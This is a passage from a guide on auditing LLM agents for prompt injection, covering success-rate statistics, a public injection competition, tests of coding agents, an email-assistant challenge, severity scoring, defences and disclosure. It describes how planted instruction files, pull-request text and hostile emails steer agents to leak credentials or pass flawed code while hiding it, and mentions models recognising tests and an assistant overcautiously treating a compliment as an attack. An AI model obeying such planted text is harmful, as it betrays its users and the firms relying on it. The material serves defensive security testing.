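The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Repeating one attack often breaks this assumption. Each attack that Isbarov and colleagues ran on GitHub gave the same result in all five runs, so the last four runs added little information about other attacks. For the same reason, they counted each of the 69 channels in the simulator comparison once, even though they had run each one five times.

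Running each of 72 scenarios ten times gives 720 attack attempts. If every attack fails and the attempts are independent, the upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 0.5 percent. If the ten runs of a scenario always agree, the test has only 72 independent results, and the limit rises to about 5 percent. The right limit is probably between these two, and a report can give both.

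A confidence interval doesn't correct for a poor choice of attacks. A tester who sends 10,000 emails in English will get a very narrow interval, but it won't apply to emails in Hindi.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

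With p = 0.5 percent and k = 100, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 percent, so a rate that sounds negligible for one invoice is a serious risk if a supplier can send 100.

The formula can also exaggerate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for a benchmark of strong attacks on an older model. One attempt succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The formula then predicts the following:

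| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario and never in nine others, for an average rate of 5 percent. For 100 attempts, the formula predicts a 99 percent chance of success. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed in the one weak scenario and never in the rest, so the average success rate across the ten scenarios is about 10 percent.

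The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it will understate the risk if an attacker learns from each response and does better on the tenth attempt than on the first. It will overstate the risk if the firm notices the early attempts and blocks the sender. Measuring success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts is better than calculating the later figures from the first.

### The 2026 public competition

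Dziemian and colleagues analysed one of the largest tests of indirect prompt injection, a competition in which participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write part of an email, code file, web page or other content the agent would read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and give a final answer that concealed it. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent messages. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a model scored the visible answer.

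The concealment requirement makes the test more realistic for harms that a user could catch in time, but it also lowers the attack success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those also passed the check on the visible answer, which gives a success rate of 8.5 percent. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7 percent of harmful actions passed that check, so its 0.5 percent success rate implies a harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. If the harm is an irreversible payment, the firm should use the harmful-action rates of 16 and 2 percent, since noticing the payment afterwards may not help.

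The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack and read the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts. Successes were 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions.

The attackers knew things that most real attackers would have to discover or guess. They saw the whole conversation leading up to their text, including the user's request and the tools the agent had used. They also knew exactly which action would count as a success, down to details such as which email to mark as read.

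Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That is fair given what the attackers knew, but the rates average attempts by experts and beginners, and an expert could do much better than the average. Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest rate, still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successful attacks also accumulated at a fairly steady pace throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of them.

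Researchers in one study reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models they had tested. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, while none that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL model worked on Opus 4.5. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore start with attacks known to have beaten a robust model. Many attacks also failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten, so one success proves that an attack can work but gives little information about how often it will.

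Developers have since released newer models, but the figures for those models come from different tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) cites OpenAI's system card, in which about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance of a breach in a real product also depends on how often attackers try and what the model can reach. In September 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injections. That claim compares the model only with Anthropic's other models on one benchmark and doesn't give a success rate for attacks on a customer's application.

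### No successes in 720 attempts, then a success

Trajectory Labs ran the test of Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned. It kept the 72 scenarios secret from Anthropic and tried each one ten times. With auto mode on, all 720 attempts against each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 failed.

This is good evidence that those models resist attacks of the kind tested. But Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them on the newer ones. The test therefore doesn't show how well Claude Code would resist someone who revised attacks against it directly.

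The test also provides little evidence of how much auto mode helped. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. A fall from two to zero could easily be chance, so most of the resistance in this test probably came from the models.

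The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied more. The attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reviewed actions automatically, and 19.03 percent when it had full access. The system card gives a third rate for indirect attacks on the model, 3.77 percent. All three rates can be correct, because the attacks and safeguards differed. Trajectory Labs built its own browser connection, so its test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

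*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Johann Rehberger's later attacks against auto mode on Opus 5 succeeded in three of five, three of five and four of five runs. Rehberger cautions that these samples are small. The Wilson interval for four successes in five runs is 38 to 96 percent, so the often-quoted 80 percent success rate is very uncertain.

The two results are compatible, because the average success rate over many attacks can be close to zero even if one of them works most of the time. Willison accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection. A test limited to prompt injection could therefore correctly measure a success rate of zero and still miss that attack. If the firm wants to know whether a stranger can cause harm by any means, the scope has to include that question.

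An auditor would need to reproduce Rehberger's attack on the client's version and settings. His success does not show that the attack still works on the current version of Claude Code, or that most attacks on Claude Code work. Anthropic had not commented publicly when The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* appeared.

### Six thousand emails to an assistant

About 2,000 people made the 6,000 failed attempts on Fernando Irarrázaval's email assistant, according to Willison (2026). If all the attempts were independent, the Wilson interval would put the true success rate below 0.07 percent.

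*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), the organiser's account written after the first 4,000 emails, gives several reasons not to use that figure. Irarrázaval says most people made one-shot attempts. The assistant did not reply to every email, so attackers often had nothing to learn from. Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker with 20 exchanges more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once.

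The assistant's behaviour also changed during the trial. After a few hundred attacks, it began to skip emails that looked similar to earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant may be far more suspicious after hundreds of attacks than when it finds a single hostile email among a week's invoices.

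Models can recognise when they are being tested, and this problem is not limited to security audits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It advises readers to consider the findings on whether the model knew it was being tested.

The trial shows that a capable model with about 15 lines of security instructions can withstand thousands of mostly simple attacks from many different people, but not that the assistant would remain useful. When someone sent a screenshot to congratulate it on the challenge's popularity, the assistant replied that the compliment might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. An assistant that treats all its mail as hostile would leak nothing, but it also wouldn't help with ordinary tasks such as handling invoices.

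A test of the invoice assistant should therefore include ordinary messages and measure how many it handles correctly. UK AISI's coding test does this with ten harmless tasks among its 45. The tester can place a few hostile invoices among many normal ones, clear the assistant's memory between runs, and check the logs to confirm that it read each invoice. The tester should count an attack in an email the assistant skipped separately from one it read and resisted.

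## Rating findings, choosing fixes and retesting

An attack success rate doesn't show how serious an attack is or what the firm should change. The audit report therefore needs a separate finding for each exposure path through which an attack succeeded, with enough detail for a developer to repeat the attack and see where to fix the application.

### What a usable finding contains

"The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection" is true of nearly every LLM feature, so it gives a developer nothing to act on. A finding for the software company's assistant might look like this, using the invented results for its code reviewer:

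| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | An outsider's instruction file makes the reviewer pass a security flaw |
| Exposure path | File on an unmerged branch → review verdict |
| Conditions | An outsider's account with no special rights; a developer asks for a review in the usual way; model, prompt and settings as recorded at the start of the test |
| Successes over attempts | The review left out the flaw in 18 of 20 runs (95% interval: 70 to 97%), against 1 of 20 without the file |
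| Evidence of the effect | All 40 reviews, and logged prompts that contain the outsider's file |
| Effect | A developer who relies on the review may merge dangerous code; no data left the company |
| Cause | The application loads instruction files from the branch under review |
| Where to fix it | The code that builds the prompt, which should load these files only from the main branch |

The stated cause needs its own evidence. Here that evidence is the logged prompts and the earlier comparison, in which the same instruction had almost no effect when it was in the pull-request description. If the finding listed the cause as "the model obeyed a malicious instruction", the developers might add a warning to the system prompt but still let the application load strangers' files.

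### An attack that works only sometimes

A low success rate should lower a finding's severity only if the attacker gets few attempts or a single success does little harm. Suppose each hostile issue filed on a repository has a 2 percent chance of making the assistant publish the build credentials. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who files 50 issues has a 64 percent chance of getting the credentials, and one success is enough. A planted text that distorts 2 percent of summaries is less serious, since each success misleads one reader, who may check the original.

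The tester can rate the harm as if the attack had worked, then adjust for how many attempts an attacker could make before somebody noticed. The report should still give the attack's measured success rate beside the rating, because the firm may later limit the number of attempts or learn that attackers can make more than it had estimated.

### Three ratings of the same finding

Testers usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 4.0, the tester answers fixed questions about how an attack reaches the system, what it requires and what it damages, and a calculator turns the answers into a score. For the specimen, the attack comes over the network, needs no privileges and depends on a developer asking for a review. If the tester counts a wrong verdict as a limited loss of integrity and nothing else, the score is 5.3 (Medium).

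Two of those answers are debatable. One concerns conditions outside the attacker's control, for which CVSS allows only two answers. A tester who decides that the two failures in 20 runs reveal such a condition would lower the score to 2.3 (Low), but would have to give the same answer for an attack that worked only once in 20 runs. The other debatable answer concerns damage to a second system. A tester who counts dangerous code in the company's product as such damage would raise the score.

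OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds to the CVSS score according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March. Its formula is

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The assistant might score 1 for taking instructions in ordinary language, and 0.5 each for autonomy, tools, use of context, unpredictability, opacity and memory. It scores 0 for changing identity, working with other agents and modifying itself, so the factors add up to 4. The threat multiplier is 0.97 when a working demonstration exists. The uplift is 4.7 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.8, which raises the score to 7.1 (High) if the company has no effective mitigation.

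That rating could change with the tester. Another tester who found the logs complete and scored opacity at 0 would get 6.9, or Medium. The formula also leaves out the attack success rate. Its unpredictability factor raises the score when the agent's behaviour varies, even if that variation makes this attack less reliable.

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems, written for flaws in its own products, rates a prompt injection by its consequence. The flaw is Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click or otherwise take part. An injection that only influences the model's output has no severity rating.

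| System | Rating of the specimen | How the success rate enters |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 5.3, Medium | One question with two possible answers |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 7.1, High | Not at all |
| Microsoft's classes | None | Microsoft considers ease of exploitation, without a formula |

An auditor who reports a CVSS score should include the value chosen for each metric, so the company can see which one to dispute. For a company that ships software to customers, High is probably the right rating for this finding because of the damage that bad code could do in its product. The AIVSS score is also High, but mainly because of general features of the agent.

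OWASP advises firms not to average scores and to ignore small differences between scores in the same band. It also treats a large uplift over a low CVSS score as a reason to restrict the agent rather than patch the underlying flaw. Restricting the agent suits cases where it has too many tools, but the specimen can be fixed more narrowly by no longer loading the outsider's file.

### Whether the injection itself is the vulnerability

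The disagreement over the specimen reflects a wider dispute about what counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft (2023) introduced its AI classes so that researchers and its own engineers could discuss the impact of a report in the same terms. The classification can affect whether a report earns a bounty. In early 2026, Microsoft ran a Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty programme for participants in a hacking event and paid only for flaws rated Critical or Important, so a researcher who could only make Copilot give a wrong answer would have earned no bounty.

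Auditors have good reason to rate only the consequence of a model obeying a planted instruction. No developer can make a language model immune to these instructions, so if obeying one counted as a vulnerability, every product would have a vulnerability that its developer could never fix. Rating the consequence also directs attention to the permissions and outgoing connections that a firm can change.

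The argument against rating findings by their consequences is that those consequences depend on what the model is connected to during the test. If an injection steers an assistant with no tools, the finding looks harmless. If the company adds a web-fetching tool a month later, the same injection may leak data, and nobody will be looking at the old report.

Much of the dispute is about which consequences count. Microsoft's list for prompt injection includes stolen data and privileged actions, but not a reviewer passing malicious code. OWASP's scoring has the opposite fault and counts too much. In one of its worked examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate results. The example involves no tools and scores 2.1 on CVSS, but it scores 7.1 on AIVSS, the same final score as the specimen.

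An auditor can rate findings by consequence, using the harms that the firm listed before the test, including false verdicts. A prompt injection that steered the model without causing a listed harm belongs in the report as an unrated observation, along with the tool or permission that would make it dangerous.

### What each kind of fix guarantees

| Fix | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
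|---|---|---|
| Remove a data source | Text from that source never reaches the model | Other sources carry the same attack |
| Remove a permission | The model cannot use that data or action | Another tool may have the same access |
| Remove a way out | Data cannot leave by that route | Other routes remain, as do false answers |
| Isolate the part that reads outside text | An injection controls only what that part can do | The isolated part passes on a false result |
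| Add a filter, or use a better-trained model | Nothing, though attacks succeed less often | An attacker finds wording that works |
| Require a person's approval | The action waits for a decision | The person approves it |

Ordinary code enforces the first four fixes, so they work whatever the model does, provided the code is correct and covers every route. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* proposes a flexible version, in which the functions a model can call change with the data it has been given. For example, the software company's assistant could lose access to the private repository as soon as it reads a public issue. A developer could still use it for both jobs in separate sessions.

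With isolation, a model call that has no tools might read an issue and return only a label from a fixed list, such as "bug" or "question". The agent that holds the credentials would see the label but not the issue. An attacker could still cause the model to return the wrong label, but could not pass their own text to the agent.

Filters and training are worth having where the firm cannot remove the exposure. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* reports similar advice from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which values such measures because they make attacks harder.

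### Nine attacks on seven defences

Isbarov and colleagues measured how well several defences protect code reviewers in automated builds, and how those defences affect the reviewers' ordinary work. They used nine attacks delivered through pull requests and five ordinary tasks, such as spotting a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and checking a security fix. They ran each one five times under every defence.

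| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't store the build's GitHub token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown (.md) files before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Combine the token setting, tool limits and file removal | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
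| Review only trusted authors' changes | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Combine all three measures with the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

When a build copies the project onto its machine, GitHub's standard copying step normally saves a temporary access token in the project's Git settings, where an agent can read it. Setting "persist-credentials" to false prevents this, and that one change blocked three thefts. It did not protect the Gemini key, which the attack took from the running Gemini program.

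Restricting the agent's tools also blocked this theft, because the agent could no longer run the command that read the key. But it also stopped the agent from completing one of the ordinary tasks, which needed the command line. All four attacks on the reviewer's judgement still worked, because a reviewer can leave a flaw out of its review without using any tools.

Removing Markdown files stopped the three of those four attacks that had arrived in instruction files. With all three measures in place, two attacks still worked. One was a pull-request description that led the reviewer to overlook the flaw. The other runs up the owner's bill and takes effect as soon as the model starts reading.

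Preventing the agent from merging changes stopped none of the nine. A person still has to merge each change, so a false approval can't put code into the product by itself. However, that person may rely on the agent's review.

The author filter stopped all nine attacks by refusing to review outsiders' changes at all. With the other three measures added, the system also stopped all nine but completed one fewer task. The measures are still worth combining because the test included only attacks from outsiders. The filter would not help against a hostile instruction file that the project had already accepted, or an attacker who had taken over a trusted contributor's account.

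For a project that accepts outside contributions, Isbarov and colleagues recommend the three measures without the filter. The advice is sensible, but the file removal needs maintenance because it covers only Markdown, and agents also load instructions from other types of file. A more general rule would exclude all agent configuration files in unmerged branches, but the agent's supplier decides which files those are and can add new ones with each release. The counts apply to this set of attacks and tasks, so two of nine does not mean a firm has a 22 percent chance of a breach.

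### How often people refuse a dangerous command

Human approval may not be a strong control, even though a person can recognise a dangerous command that a filter would miss. Anthropic ran the 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers, mentioned earlier, on its own product, Claude Code, and hired the testers through a research vendor. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused a dangerous command that replaced the text of an ordinary approval request. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

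In this study, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so human review added almost nothing to the automatic check.

Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of requests to run a command but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. People seem to pay more attention when they are asked rarely and about the whole task.

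Anthropic designed the study and published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own code at risk and might have taken more care on a real project. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Still, a rate of 13.6 percent is too low for a firm to count routine approval requests as a strong defence without testing its own staff. Approval is likely to work better when it is limited to a few important actions and the request clearly shows the recipient, the amount or the changed files.

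### The French and German design principles

In *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, ANSSI and the BSI call for human supervision of critical decisions. This fits that evidence better than human approval of every step. ANSSI's page for the paper is dated 12 May 2026, but Privacy Daily had already reported its publication in August 2025, in *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025), though that article named the wrong French agency.

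"Zero trust" means that no part of a system gets access merely because it is inside the system. A university repository's summary of the ANSSI and BSI paper lists six principles. Applied to the software company's assistant, they might lead to these requirements:

- **Authentication and authorisation.** Each tool checks the rights of the developer who made the request.
- **Input and output restrictions.** The application ignores instruction files from unmerged branches and blocks images from outside addresses.
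- **Sandboxing.** The assistant runs away from the build system and its credentials.
- **Monitoring, reporting and controlling.** Someone can see what the assistant did and stop it.
- **Threat intelligence.** The security team follows new attacks and adds them to its tests.
- **Awareness.** Developers know that a summary or review may be wrong.

The principles are voluntary and don't prescribe particular technologies. According to slides from A-SIT (2025), an Austrian information security centre, each one comes with risk scenarios and specific countermeasures. An auditor can use the list to check which kinds of control are missing, but a firm could have a control for each of the six principles and still have the flaw in the specimen.

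### Retesting a fix

A retest starts by repeating the original attack under the recorded conditions, with the same number of runs. If the attack now fails, the tester has to find out whether the fix stopped it or only blocked its wording. Microsoft's first fix for the self-copying Word instructions only blocked the wording, and the attack worked again with a different task.

The kind of fix determines what evidence the tester needs. If the software company stops loading instruction files from unmerged branches, the logged prompt should no longer contain those files, and a few runs can confirm that. If the company tells the model to distrust such files, only the attack's success rate can show an improvement. Even 0 successes in 20 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 16 percent, so testing this fix requires many more runs.

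The tester then varies the attack. For the specimen, this means:

- rewording the instruction and translating it
- putting the file in a subfolder or under another name that the agent recognises
- using other kinds of configuration file that the agent loads
- moving the instruction to the pull-request description and the code comments

Developers should not see the new attacks for retesting until they finish the fix. Anthropic describes a two-week test of auto mode by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo handed over successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, which is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Apollo had shared.

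It also missed about 2 percent of the attacks it had caught before. A tester who repeats only the successful attacks wouldn't notice these new misses, so a retest should include some of the attacks that failed the first time. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo built these attacks to find weaknesses, so these figures are not the miss rates in ordinary use.

Finally, the tester checks that the feature still works. The reviewer should find the planted flaw about as often as it did without an attack, and should still follow the company's own instruction file on the main branch. A fix that made it ignore both files would pass the security test but remove guidance the reviewer needs.

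### When a result expires

A passed retest applies to the configuration that the testers recorded. Isbarov and colleagues expect their own results to go out of date, since a supplier can close a route or open a new one in any release. These changes should lead to new tests:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version behind the same name | Every attack that depended on the model's refusal, and the ordinary tasks |
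| A new system prompt or document template | The same attacks, and a check of which texts reach the model |
| A new tool, or a changed description | Every path that the tool adds, and attacks that use one tool's text to affect another |
| A wider permission or a new credential | Leaks and unwanted actions, including injections that were harmless before |
| A new version of the agent program | The prepared-folder test, and the list of instruction files it loads |
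| A changed filter or approval setting | Every attack that the filter or approval had stopped |

A change in permissions can alter a finding's severity even if the attack's success rate stays the same, so the firm should also review old ratings. It can run short automated tests after every release and leave the search for new kinds of attack to periodic audits.

### When the flaw is in a supplier's product

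If the flaw is in a supplier's code for loading instruction files, the software company can't repair it, and the supplier's other customers probably have it too. The testers should tell the company at once and recommend that it switch off automatic reviews or restrict them to trusted authors, because the supplier's fix can take months. The contract should state who reports such flaws and when the testers may publish them.

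Before contacting the supplier, the testers reproduce the attack in a clean account with invented data. This shows whether the fault depends on the client's settings and keeps the client's code and prompts out of the report. Isbarov and colleagues sent GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google full instructions for reproducing their attacks, along with proposed countermeasures. They released the attack texts only after the agreed disclosure period ended.

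The supplier's rules affect how it will treat the report. In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) extended its bounty programme to all its online services by default, including new ones from the day of release. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Microsoft also wants to hear about flaws in third-party and open-source code that affect those services. But the severity classes still matter, so the supplier may not act on a report that describes only a successful injection. The testers should demonstrate the worst effect they can safely produce in their own account.

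They should also ask for a CVE number, the public identifier of a known flaw. The German consultancy Secorvo points out that many patching and monitoring tools can't issue a warning without one, so administrators may learn too late that their systems are vulnerable.

A supplier may reply that the behaviour is intended, as Anthropic did about the programs that start when a user trusts a folder. The finding then stays open in the client's report, with the supplier's dated reply attached. The client still has to restrict the feature, replace it or accept the risk.
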